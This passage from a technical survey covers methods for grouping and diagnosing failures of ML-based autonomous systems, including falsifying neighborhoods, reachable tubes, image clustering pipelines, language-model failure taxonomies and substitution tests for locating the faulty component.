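A tester can also start with a single counterexample and measure how far its settings can change before the failure disappears. Varying one setting at a time can mislead, as Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi show in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems* with a simulated automatic transmission. Its input is the position of the accelerator at seven moments. When they varied the seven values one by one, only the fifth seemed to matter, and each of the others could take any value. When they varied all seven together, four had to stay within narrow ranges for the failure to persist. Varying one value at a time hid this because the other values could make up for the change.

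They therefore search for a falsifying neighborhood, a box of settings around the counterexample in which at least 99% of random draws fail. They use a solver to find candidate boxes that contain the original failure and exclude every successful run. They then run 1,300 new simulations inside a box and accept it only if all of them fail. If the true failure rate in the box were just 99%, the probability of this would be 0.99^1300, or about two in a million. If any run succeeds, they shrink the box and repeat the test with new runs, because the runs used to choose a box can't also confirm it.

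The narrow sides of the box show which settings matter to this failure. In a simulated artificial pancreas with 111 settings, the box for one failure was narrower than the full range in only four, including the time and size of the first meal. Grouping counterexamples whose boxes are narrow in the same settings would be more meaningful than grouping them by distance.

Testing one box for the emergency braking system would take 26 hours at 1.2 minutes per run. Diwakaran and colleagues also trained decision trees on the first batch of simulations. Training took under a minute, but the trees classified only 66% to 86% of held-out runs correctly. The box method also assumes that small changes in the settings cause small changes in robustness. Scene parameters such as cloud type can't change by small amounts, so a tester would need a separate box for each type.

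*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a less strict way to enlarge a group of failures in autonomous driving software. The method varies a known failure and sorts each new run as invalid, no failure, a different failure or a failure with the same root cause. A run gets the last label only if its symptom and the evidence in its record match those of the known failure. This checks whether the failures are similar, but never removes the suspected cause.

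### Grouping by starting state

Chakraborty and Bansal group failures by the state in which the system starts, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and keep the environment fixed. Their tool is the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in failure within a given time. For TaxiNet, they defined failure as leaving the runway, 10 m or more from the centerline, which is much looser than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. Let l(x) be the margin that remains in state x, which is 10 m minus the distance from the centerline. Then

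V(x) = minimum of l over the whole run that starts at x

and the tube contains every x for which V(x) is zero or less. V is the robustness from the earlier sections, worked out for every starting state.

Simulating a full run from each state would be very slow. Chakraborty and Bansal instead laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. They rendered one camera image for each point and recorded how the controller would steer. This tells them where the aircraft goes next from every point, and V follows by working backward:

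V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and V(next state)

An image has to be rendered only once, even if it would appear in hundreds of simulated runs. The whole computation took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. That estimate is consistent with about a million runs of 6 seconds each, but the paper also gives a figure of about 100,000 runs, which would take only a week.

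To see the groups, the researchers took slices of the tube, each showing which combinations of sideways position and heading lead to failure at a fixed distance along the runway. At 110 m, the morning slice had an unusually large failure region for aircraft that started on the right with a negative heading. The researchers simulated one run from this region, found the runway marking that the network misread as the centerline, and confirmed the diagnosis by editing the images.

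They then overlaid the 9 pm slice on the morning one. The region at 110 m was smaller at night because the network could not detect the marking in the dark. At 190 m, a region near the left edge of the runway appeared only at night, when the centerline was too dim. The slices show these opposite effects separately because they occur in different places, whereas an error table with one column for time of day would have combined them into a single weak trend.

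The advantage over random testing is smaller than it appears from the figures. On average, one random run in 145 produces the marking failure, so the roughly 3,900 runs a tester could simulate in 6.5 hours would include about 27 of these failures. Random testing would therefore also have found the problem, but the tester would have had to notice that 27 scattered runs belonged together, whereas in the slice the failures form one visible patch.

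The method's main limit is the number of state variables. For an indoor robot with five, the grid had 24 million points and the computation took 6.5 days. Each time of day or type of weather also needs its own tube. The controller can fail for different reasons in neighboring states, so a patch is only a suggested group, and Chakraborty and Bansal examined the patches by hand.

### Why the largest group may not be the most common failure

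The size of a group depends on how the tester sampled, so the largest group is not necessarily the one to fix first. Guided searches are designed to return to places where they have already found failures. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive sampling for varied counterexamples, because active sampling tends to produce similar ones.

Fremont and colleagues provide a clear example. They applied a cross-entropy sampler to a retrained version of TaxiNet for about 1,200 runs, starting from the program that had spread the aircraft's starting points evenly over 2,000 m of runway. The sampler ended up with about 79% of its probability on a single 200 m stretch around the runway crossing:

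| Start along the runway | Share in the original program | Share after the search | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% | 0.13 |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% | 0.63 |
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| everywhere else | 70% | 1% | 70 |

This helps find where the network is weak, but a clustering program would report one very large group and little else. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how to correct for this. The tester gives each run a weight equal to its probability in the original program divided by its probability under the sampler, then adds up the weights instead of counting runs.

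Suppose that 1,000 runs from the final sampler include 600 failures near the crossing and one failure in "everywhere else". The 600 have a total weight of 76 and the one has a weight of 70, so they represent 7.6% and 7% of runs in the original program. The two problems are about equally common, although one group has 600 times as many failures. The 7% estimate is very uncertain, because only about 10 of the 1,000 runs started in "everywhere else", and a second failure there would have doubled it to 14%. To estimate frequencies, it is usually safer to draw a fresh random sample from the original program than to reweight, and then assign the failures in that sample to the groups that the guided search found.

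*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights part of the search method. A generative model learns a distribution p of plausible scenarios and their outcomes. The search then samples from a distribution proportional to p·exp(βS), where S is a score that is higher for scenarios closer to failure and β sets how strongly the search favors them. A tester could undo this preference by weighting each sample by exp(−βS), which would recover frequencies under the learned model. Khandait and colleagues point out that this model may not represent the real system faithfully.

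Other recent work tries to reproduce the full range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, with the cross-entropy method. In some regions, the diffusion model scored 0.90 for coverage, a measure of how much of the true variety of failures the samples include, and the cross-entropy method scored 0.48. But a model trained to match the true distribution can still miss rare failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a car met another vehicle coming from one of four roads at an intersection. Failures were much more frequent with vehicles from the north, and a single model trained on all four roads missed the other failures. The researchers had to train one model per road, which they could do only because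 they already knew the groups.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, make variety part of the goal. They vary 25 settings of a robot's workspace, including object positions, lighting and the camera's pose, and sort the resulting scenes into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The search maximizes

sum over all cells of (highest failure rate found in the cell)

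Near-copies of one failure fall into the same cell and count only once, so the search gains more by filling new cells. The number of filled cells doesn't measure how often a robot would fail. Zhao and colleagues also want successful runs to retrain the robot on, so they set a scene's failure rate to zero if all four attempts in it fail. Scenes that the robot can never handle therefore add nothing to the total, although a tester looking for causes would want to see them first. The cells are based on the policy's activations at the start of each run, so two scenes with very different settings share a cell if they produce similar activations.

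## Grouping failures by what the camera saw

Grouping by scene parameters works only for factors that someone recorded. The aircraft's shadow in the taxiing study and the pedestrians in the car-detector study were not recorded, and videos of robots at work often have no scene parameters. A tester can still group such failures by the camera images, the activations those images produce in the network, or written descriptions of what happened.

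### From a picture to a group

To group failures by image, software first turns each failing image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then shortens the vectors and groups images whose vectors are close together. An engineer looks through each group for something the images share. Raw pixels make poor vectors because a small camera movement changes many pixel values even if the scene is the same.

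HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) uses relevance heatmaps instead. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced the method, and *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) describes a tool that implements it. A relevance heatmap scores each unit in a layer by how much it contributed to the network's output. HUDD computes these scores by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and works backward layer by layer to the pixels. In its simplest form, a unit that supplied three quarters of a later unit's input receives three quarters of that unit's relevance.

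For two failing images with heatmaps A and B, HUDD computes

distance = √( sum over all units of (A − B)² )

HUDD then applies hierarchical clustering, which starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges close groups. It does this separately for each layer of the network and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. Two images therefore end up in the same group if mostly the same units were responsible for the network's output.

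In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) point out that HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company that bought its network may not have. They also note that most units in a layer have little to do with a given error, and that the many tiny differences between them add up to noise in the distance.

Their alternative, SAFE, makes the vectors with VGG-16, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, instead of with the tested network. It passes each failing image through VGG-16 and takes the 512 numbers that the image-processing layers produce. These numbers reflect edges, textures and objects in the image, but not how the tested network responded to it.

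A tester can shorten the vectors with PCA by keeping only the first few components. A newer method, UMAP, links each image to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the images on a flat map so that linked images stay close together.

K-means forms compact clusters, which caused trouble with the crossing bands of scene parameters. DBSCAN groups images by density. It marks an image as a core point if enough other images lie within a distance ε of it, joins core points that are within ε of each other, and adds their remaining neighbors to the group. It treats any image left over as noise. The groups can have any shape, which could help with a cause like the aircraft's moving shadow. Images from early and late afternoon would look quite different, but a chain of images between them would connect the two. DBSCAN could keep the whole chain in one group, while K-means would probably split it. HDBSCAN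 is a variant in which ε can differ from group to group.

For the last step, analysts in SAFE's user study needed to see only five random images per group to identify the cause correctly.

### Planting causes to check the groups

Groups of ordinary failures are hard to check because nobody knows the true causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by creating failures with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered each one so that the network failed. Each alteration meets the removal test for a root cause, because the network handled the image correctly without it.

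The researchers altered images in nine ways. Four affected the whole picture: noise, blur, darkness, and shrinking the picture inside a black border. The other five added something to the scene: a hand or a mask over the face, sunglasses, ordinary glasses, or an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the back seat. Four of the six networks watch people inside a car, for example to check where the driver is looking or whether someone has left a child behind. Of the other two, one predicts a steering angle and one locates other cars. Some alterations made sense for only one or two networks, so there were 29 combinations of network and cause. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary failures. All the tests used single images, with no vehicle driving.

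They scored the groups in two ways. The purity of a group is

purity = (images with the group's most common planted cause) / (all images in the group)

Coverage is the share of planted causes covered by at least one group. A group covers a cause if 90% or more of its images have that cause. A group of 20 images covers blur if 19 are blurred (95% purity), but not if only 17 are (85%). The researchers ignored groups that contained no planted failures.

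They compared 99 pipelines, combining 11 kinds of vector with three options for shortening the vector (PCA, UMAP or no shortening) and three clustering algorithms. Eight kinds of vector came from four pretrained networks, each used both unchanged and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on images from the task. Two came from heatmaps, and one came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them.

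Average purity ranged from 25% to 95%, and coverage from 0% to 100%. Changing a single component could ruin a good pipeline:

| Vector | Shortened by | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3 (another pretrained network) | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
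| VGG-16 | UMAP | HDBSCAN | 74.0% | 41.2% |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the pipeline in the first row, mainly because it handled rare causes best. The last row is the most surprising, since one would expect extra training on relevant images to help. The researchers had left the planted failures out of that training, as an engineer would have to with unforeseen causes. They think the networks learned to distinguish things like gaze directions and lost general features that would have revealed blur or a strange object.

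They explain the weak results for heatmaps differently. Blur affects every pixel, but a heatmap mainly records which parts of the image influenced the output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps may differ so much that the two images end up in separate groups.

The planted causes probably made the task easier for pretrained networks. A blur radius of 30 pixels or a cut in brightness to 30% is a large change, and real causes can be subtler. To check this, the researchers also ran the pipelines on ordinary failures of three networks. They used simulator settings to guess the causes, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two of the network's output categories. Heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN now had the highest purity, 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended pipeline. The recommended pipeline still covered every cause,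 while the heatmaps covered 91% of them.

How far heatmaps lag on planted causes is unclear because the published figures disagree. For these three networks, the purity of that heatmap pipeline is between 59% and 70% in the detailed results but 99% in a summary table. The recommended pipeline is near the top in both.

### Rare causes and surplus groups

In the main comparison, every planted cause of a network's failures had the same number of images, which is unlikely with real failures. Attaoui and colleagues therefore made 60 more sets, with a random number of images for each cause. The recommended pipeline always covered causes that accounted for at least 18% of the failing images, and it covered rarer ones 85% of the time. K-means with vectors from ResNet-50, another pretrained network, covered them 77% and 34% of the time. No pipeline did well with causes that made up less than 5% of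 the images. DBSCAN needs a minimum number of neighbors to start a group, so it may treat a handful of unusual images as noise or attach them to another group. It's therefore worth checking the ungrouped images by hand, at least if a rare failure could be dangerous.

The good pipelines also produce too many groups. The recommended one made 174 groups for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. Extra groups do not lower purity, since a program that put every image in its own group would score 100%. K-means made only 24 groups from the same vectors but missed more causes. The researchers argue that surplus groups add little work, because three quarters of the groups have at most 13 images and an engineer can look through them quickly. That is reasonable if the goal is to find every cause, but an engineer cannot count the groups to learn how many separate problems the network has.

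### From images back to settings

An engineer can easily name the problem in a group of blurred pictures, but would find it harder to say what a group of faces at slightly odd angles has in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) proposes SEDE, a method that describes each group by simulator parameters. It is meant for networks that engineers train partly on simulated images and then test on real ones. For each group of failing real images, SEDE searches for parameter values that produce many varied images, some that the network gets right and some that it gets wrong. It uses these images to derive an expression that limits the parameters, such as "head turned more than 40 degrees to the left, light from the right" (an invented example).

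The result is a rule like those Kim and colleagues learned from their error table, but for photographs that had no such table. The rule can use only the simulator's settings. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a shadow that changes how the network perceives the shape of a nose. The simulator has no setting for the shadow, which depends on the direction and strength of the light and the position of the head. A rule could describe the shadow only through a combination of these settings, and an engineer might not recognize the shadow from that combination.

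### Sorting written explanations

Some failures do not show in any single image. If a robot puts a mug in the sink but never turns on the tap, every frame may look normal. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) therefore have a vision-language model write an explanation for each failure. They then group the explanations.

A video has too many frames to process, so the program keeps only those that differ from one another. Starting at the moment of failure, it steps back through the video and keeps each frame whose similarity to the last one kept is below a set threshold. It then does the same going forward. It measures similarity with CLIP, a pretrained network that turns images into vectors. The vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the selected frames and proposes a cause.

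A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the explanations into named groups and determines how many to use. Its answer depends on how the request is worded, so the method words the request several ways and has the model merge the resulting candidate taxonomies into one. The model then assigns each explanation to the groups that fit it best, or marks it as an outlier.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated and 30 real videos of robots failing at household tasks. Experts had already written down the reason for each failure and defined eight failure modes. The explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated videos and 56.7% of the real ones, as scored by a language model. Selecting frames at a fixed rate instead gave at most 69% and 43%. Gemini also received the task and the robot's planned actions, so these figures don't show how well it does from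 video alone.

The merged taxonomy scored 1.0 for coverage, which means that all eight expert modes had a full match. Coverage is measured differently here than in the image study. It is the highest similarity, from 0 to 1, that any discovered group reached for each expert mode, averaged over the modes. Single taxonomies, before merging, averaged 0.90. The measure compares names and descriptions, so a group could match an expert mode perfectly and still contain the wrong videos. The assignment test addresses this. Its F1 score was 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for a simpler method that matched explanations to groups by the similarity of their vectors. An explanation with a wrong detail can still be assigned to the right group, which may be why the F1 score is higher than the accuracy of the explanations.

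Language models produced the explanations and groups, and language models also scored the explanations and coverage. The same model, o4-mini, made the groups and scored how well they matched the expert modes. For the real videos, Gemini ranked first of the five models compared according to the language-model judge, but last by a standard measure of text similarity. Text similarity depends a good deal on wording, so the judge is probably the better guide, but someone should check a sample of its judgments by hand.

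The method also sorted the collisions of a robot that steers through simulated offices by camera into sensible groups, such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Several groups matched failure types that Chakraborty and Bansal had earlier identified by hand, although Bansal is an author of both papers. Retraining the robot on data chosen with the help of these groups reduced its failures more than retraining on uniformly collected data.

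A name like "misjudged narrow gap" implies more than the video can show. The language model had images of a robot hitting something beside a gap but no access to the robot's network, so it couldn't tell whether the robot misjudged the gap or judged it correctly and turned too late. Gupta and colleagues warn that these models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, and they suggest checking causes in simulation. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) gives the language model an overhead diagram of the scene along with the selected frames. In one example, the model used the diagram to work out that a cup had not moved. Such evidence makes the description of events more reliable, but it doesn't show why the robot acted as it did.

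### Grouping by the robot's movements and activations

The robot's movements offer another way to sort failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes three patterns in the failed runs of VLA policies: the robot almost stops, keeps making large movements without getting anywhere, or repeats the same useless action, such as a grasp that never succeeds. Different policies tend to fail in different ways. A program can recognize these patterns from the size of the movements and how much they change over time. The patterns are useful for detecting a failure but not for identifying its cause, since dim light and an unfamiliar object could both make a robot miss its grasp.

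It also matters which moment the tester compares. The final images of most failures of the vehicle on the line would show grass, whatever had driven it off. *Zetta ζ* (2026), which presents a system for improving robots automatically, groups failed runs by the first moment at which they depart from successful ones:

t = the first time at which distance(state, matching state in successful runs) > ε

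The system groups failed runs by the moment of departure and its context, such as the robot's position relative to the object and the first task step it missed. This should separate failures that end alike but begin differently. The system then selects the most central run of each group for detailed diagnosis. The departure may come some time after the network's first bad estimate, and the length of the delay depends on ε.

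Failures might be detectable earlier from activations, because the policy computes them before it moves. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict failures from a VLA policy's activations and name the type of failure. The network chooses from ten fixed types, including acting on the wrong object, failing to grasp, putting the object in the wrong place and getting stuck. Gemini labeled the training runs from video. At each step, the researchers average the policy's activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network processes these numbers, carrying information from one step to the next.

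They tested the classifier on 1,258 simulated failures of the policy GR00T-N1.7. Some types were rare, so they merged the smallest ones, which left seven. They also gave every type equal weight in the score:

| | Random guess | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, correct type ranked first | 14% | 34–36% | 20–26% |
| Simulation, correct type in top three | 43% | 65–70% | 56–60% |
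| Real robot, correct type ranked first | 20% | 54% | 22% |

The activations contain some information about the type of failure, but on new tasks the classifier's first prediction is usually wrong, and on the real robot it was hardly better than chance. This is partly because the classifier has to make its prediction at its first alarm, which is supposed to come before the failure. When the researchers had it predict at the labeled moment of failure instead, accuracy on new simulated tasks rose to about 30%.

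Podolinsky and colleagues want to choose a response, such as a retry or a stop, while the robot is running, and a shortlist of three failure types may be enough for that. Fixed types are less suited to diagnosis because they cannot reveal an unexpected problem. They also describe how the task failed rather than what caused the failure. "Failing to grasp" accounted for 57% of the real robot's failures, and those could have many different causes.

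Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to get closer to the cause of failures. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate a policy's activations into features, and interpret the features by relating them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. How far such features can be trusted is a separate question.

### What each representation picks up

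In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) took the first camera image from failed runs of the policy OpenVLA under visual corruptions, such as blur, fog, dim light or a shifted camera. They mapped these images once using vectors from SigLIP, a general image-and-text network, and once using OpenVLA's internal features. The types of corruption formed more distinct groups on the SigLIP map, even though OpenVLA's features come from the system that failed.

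Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional vectors can be misleading, but Sobolewski and colleagues also report numerical results that support the same conclusion. They trained a model to estimate how much the risk of failure would fall without a given corruption. For the policy π0.5, the average error of these estimates was 0.019 with SigLIP vectors and 0.048 with the policy's internal features. For OpenVLA, the errors were 0.095 and 0.104, a difference too small to mean much given the variation between training runs.

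This agrees with the poor results that Attaoui and colleagues had with fine-tuned networks. A network that learns a task can discard visual details that the task does not require, and those details may be what an engineer needs to recognize the problem. The best choice therefore depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Basis for the groups | Separates well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance heatmaps | failures in which different parts of the image influenced the output | causes that affect the whole image, such as blur |
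| Features from a general image network | visible conditions, such as fog, darkness or an added object | whether the condition affected the tested network |
| The policy's activations | to some extent, types of failed action | the type of visual corruption |
| Written explanations | events over time, such as a skipped step | causes that do not show in the video |
| The robot's movements | how and when a run went wrong | anything in the scene |

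A tester can first group failures by their images and then check whether the runs in each group also went wrong in the same way.

### When similar pictures mislead

All these methods assume that failures that resemble each other share a cause. This assumption could mislead an engineer in an experiment by Sobolewski and colleagues, who had a real robot arm try to put a cube in a bowl 25 times under each condition. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, but an extra object on the table raised it by only 4, or one run in 25. Because the object is plainly visible, a program that groups by image could easily put the failed runs with the object together. An engineer would see what those runs had in common, but removing the object would hardly help. The tester can guard against this by sorting images from successful runs into the same groups. If the object is about as common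 among the successes as among the failures, it is probably not the cause.

Failures with the same cause can also look different. In the study with planted causes, the recommended pipeline sorted the failures of a network that estimates the position of a driver's head into 77 groups, although the researchers had planted only eight causes. Most of these groups were very pure, so an engineer would have found the right cause in nearly all of them, but would have kept finding the same few causes. If a cause were subtler than blur or a mask, the engineer might not notice the repetition and could mistake each group for a new problem. So if removing a suspected cause fixes one group, it makes sense to try the same change on the others before looking for more causes.

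## Finding which part of the system failed

Before engineers blame a shadow or an obstacle's shape, they need to know which part of the system failed. The vehicle may have left the line because the network misjudged its position (perception), the software chose a bad path (planning), or the steering commands did not follow a good path (control). It may also have started so far from the line, or so fast, that no steering could have helped. An engineer who doesn't check this first could spend days studying camera images of a failure that perfect vision would not have prevented.

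### Replacing the estimates with the truth

In a modular system, engineers can check the network with a substitution test. They re-run each counterexample with the same starting state, weather and controller, but in every frame they give the controller the true position from the simulator instead of the network's estimate. If the run now meets the specification, the failure depended on the network's errors. If it still fails, they can replace the controller's commands with the best steering that a planner with full knowledge can find. If the run fails even then, the vehicle was physically unable to meet the specification.

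In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues re-ran counterexamples using the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's predictions. Every re-run met the requirement, so they attributed all the failures to the network's mispredictions. These failures included runs that began at a large angle or far from the centerline, which could otherwise have been attributed to the aircraft's turning ability. The controller could handle those starts when given the true errors, so the problem was that the network misread images taken from unusual positions.

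The result does not show which of the two estimates caused the problem, or in which frames. Replacing one estimate at a time would help identify the estimate, and replacing both for only a few seconds would help identify the frames, but the team reports neither test. A better network may not be the only fix, since a controller that averaged its inputs over several frames might have tolerated the shorter errors.

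### The same comparison from every starting state

Re-running counterexamples covers only the starting states that the search found. Chakraborty and Bansal made the comparison over a grid of starting states. They computed the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states that lead to failure, once with the real network and once with an "ideal" network that always returned the aircraft's true position and heading. Every state that failed with the ideal network also failed with the real one. They attribute the failures that occur only with the real network to vision.

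Most of these extra failures began near the left and right edges of the runway. The network's errors were also unusually large there when the aircraft pointed away from the centerline, because the camera saw only a small part of the runway. The real failure region was larger on the right side than on the left, while the ideal one was symmetric, so the aircraft's motion and the controller could not have caused the asymmetry. Chakraborty and Bansal traced it to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centerline.

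States that fail in both versions need a different explanation, and the comparison alone does not say whether it is the controller or physics. The published formulas allow a rough calculation. While an aircraft with speed v turns from an outward angle θ until it is parallel to the centerline, at a steady rate ω in radians per second, it drifts sideways by

drift = v(1 − cos θ) / ω

An aircraft that starts 8.5 m from the centerline, moving at 5 m/s and heading 28 degrees away from the centerline, has 1.5 m left before the runway edge. A steady turn of 25 degrees per second would limit its drift to 1.3 m. But even with perfect estimates, the controller starts turning at only about 19 degrees per second and then eases off (assuming its weighted sum is in degrees), so the aircraft drifts more than 1.7 m and leaves the runway. Stronger steering would have prevented this failure. Starting 9.9 m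 out at the same speed and angle, the aircraft would have to turn at about 335 degrees per second to stay on the runway, which is physically impossible.

Chakraborty and Bansal did not compute an ideal version for their indoor robot. They argue that the robot is fully controllable, so with perfect vision it could reach its goal from anywhere outside an obstacle. This can only be approximately true, because a robot moving toward a wall a centimeter away may not have room to stop. A tester also could not replace the network's output with a true value, because the network outputs a waypoint to drive toward, and there is no single correct waypoint.

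### When two parts fail only together

The substitution test works best when each part's performance doesn't depend on the others. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) points out that machine-learned models are rarely this independent, because nobody has written down exactly what they should do. Improving one model can therefore make the whole system worse.

A controller tuned to its network's usual errors is an example. Suppose that at each step the vehicle corrects its distance from the line by

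new offset = offset − 2.2 × estimated offset

If the network always outputs half the true offset, each new offset is −0.1 times the old one, and the vehicle quickly settles on the line. If the controller receives the true offset instead, the factor becomes −1.2, and the vehicle swings from side to side, farther each time. A tester who substituted the true value would see a working system fail and might conclude that the network was fine and the controller broken. Repeating some *successful* runs with true values as well can reveal that the controller depends on the network's error.

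Two parts can also be acceptable separately but fail together. If the network's error pushes the vehicle 0.8 m off the line and the controller overshoots by 0.9 m, each error alone is within the 1.5 m limit, but together they reach 1.7 m. Correcting either part removes the failure, so the tester will blame whichever part they correct first. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a harder case, a photo-captioning system whose components' errors were so intertwined that nobody could separate their effects on the final caption.

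### Systems that fuse several sensors

Self-driving software often has ten or more perception modules, some of which combine data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A mistake in one module spreads to every module after it, so a monitor that compares each output with the correct one will flag many modules that only passed on a bad input. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) uses repeated substitution to find the modules where the errors start.

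Their method begins with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each module to the modules that use its output. To test a suspect module, the method replaces its output, a list of detected objects, with the list it should have produced, then reruns the software to see whether the failure disappears. Where two branches of the graph merge, the method first corrects the branch with fewer modules. If this repairs the merged output, it searches only that branch. Within a branch, it corrects the first half of the modules together. If the failure persists, the second half must contain a fault, and the method divides that half again. It also checks the first half separately, since both halves may contain faults.

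The researchers tested the method on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported in Autoware, an open-source driving system. It identified the responsible modules with an average F1 score of 95.4%, compared with 75.0% for the best of three earlier methods, and needed about three re-runs per failure. The score compares the answer with the closest correct set of modules. When the researchers instead compared it with all the modules that played a part, the score for the full camera and lidar system fell to 78.3%. All these failures were perception errors, such as a missed traffic cone, and did not necessarily lead to a crash.

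Wang and colleagues assume that any one fault along a path is enough to cause the failure, and leave open cases where several faults cause it only in combination. They say they found no such case in Autoware, but some of their examples come close. In one, a lidar detector missed a cyclist beside a car, and a separate clustering module merged the cyclist with the car. They say repairing either path may solve the problem, so the failure seems to have required both mistakes.

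A test on Apollo, another driving system, shows that a single substitution can mislead. The system missed a pedestrian, and correcting the camera's object detector made no difference because the fusion module was discarding the detector's results. The system detected the pedestrian only when the researchers corrected both, so a tester who had corrected the detector alone would have wrongly concluded that it was not at fault.

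The method can also show that perception did not cause a failure. In one case, an Autoware vehicle stopped in front of an uphill ramp. The researchers ruled out the object-recognition modules and then found that the planning software was also reading raw lidar data, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle.

### Policies with no estimate to replace

An end-to-end policy produces no position estimate that a tester could correct. Researchers studying VLA policies therefore usually assign a failure to a phase of the task, such as reaching, grasping, carrying or releasing, or to a broad type of mistake. *WorldFailBench* (2026) separates planning failures, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside, from execution failures, in which the robot attempts the right step but does not complete it. According to its guidelines, the labels describe observable behavior and do not establish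 causes inside the policy.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) divides failures in a similar way, but treats one group as evidence that the policy misunderstood the scene, even though video alone cannot establish that.

Most failed runs contain several mistakes, so the label also depends on which one the researchers choose. Suppose a robot grips a mug too close to the rim, the mug tilts and hits a bowl, and the robot drops the mug. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest meaningful failure event, which here is the bad grip. *Spa-Bench* (2026) uses the problem judged most directly responsible for the outcome as its main label, which could well be the drop, and records the others as secondary.

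Naming the earliest event in a failure has become common. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for the first departure from the ideal movement, and *FailPatch* (2026) has a vision-language model mark the first visible mistake that will probably ruin the task if the robot does not correct it. This condition matters because a robot may miss its first grasp, succeed on the second and later drop the object for an unrelated reason. Current policies seldom recover like this, though. In the SO-101 benchmark, two policies recovered from only 6.5% and 3.2% of their failures.

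Grasping was the most common root failure in the study by Zheng and colleagues, with 267 of 424 cases (63.0%). In another 22.6% the robot attempted no action, and in 5.2% it handled the wrong object. A vision-language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The text describes 150 failed runs divided into 424 attempts, but the table lists 424 failed runs, so it is unclear what the researchers counted. If the table counts attempts, a robot that missed the same object five times would add five grasp failures, which the earliest-event rule should prevent. In the 2025 benchmark, only 32% of 180 failures were attributed to grasping or the approach to it. The two studies used different tasks and categories, so neither figure is a general rate for VLA policies.

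The first visible symptom may also come later than the first error. If the vehicle's network makes its first serious error at 4.0 seconds, an observer might notice the drift at 5 seconds, and the vehicle might cross the 1.5 m limit at 7. In a modular system, the tester can find that error by comparing the logged estimates with the true values, although many earlier errors will have been harmless. With an end-to-end policy, a video shows only the drift. An engineer who reads "grasp failed" therefore knows to examine the moments before the grasp, but not whether the policy misread the image, misinterpreted the instruction or moved badly.

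### Holding the grasp fixed

Repeated trials can give better evidence than watching a single run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, use a robot that first chooses a grasp and then leaves the rest of the task to a learned policy. To find out which stage is at fault, they keep the grasp fixed and run the policy 100 times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. They label the failures as follows:

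| Success rate with this grasp | Other evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| any | the gripper holds a part the task needs free, such as the tip of a hook | unsuitable grasp |
| 20% or less | the object slips or falls | unstable grasp |
| 80% or more | none required | planning or control |
| in between | | uncertain; discarded or given a mixed label |

A grasp that usually leads to success is unlikely to be the cause of an occasional failure. A low success rate is weaker evidence that the grasp is at fault, because the policy could be handling a good grasp badly. The rule therefore also requires a slip or a drop.

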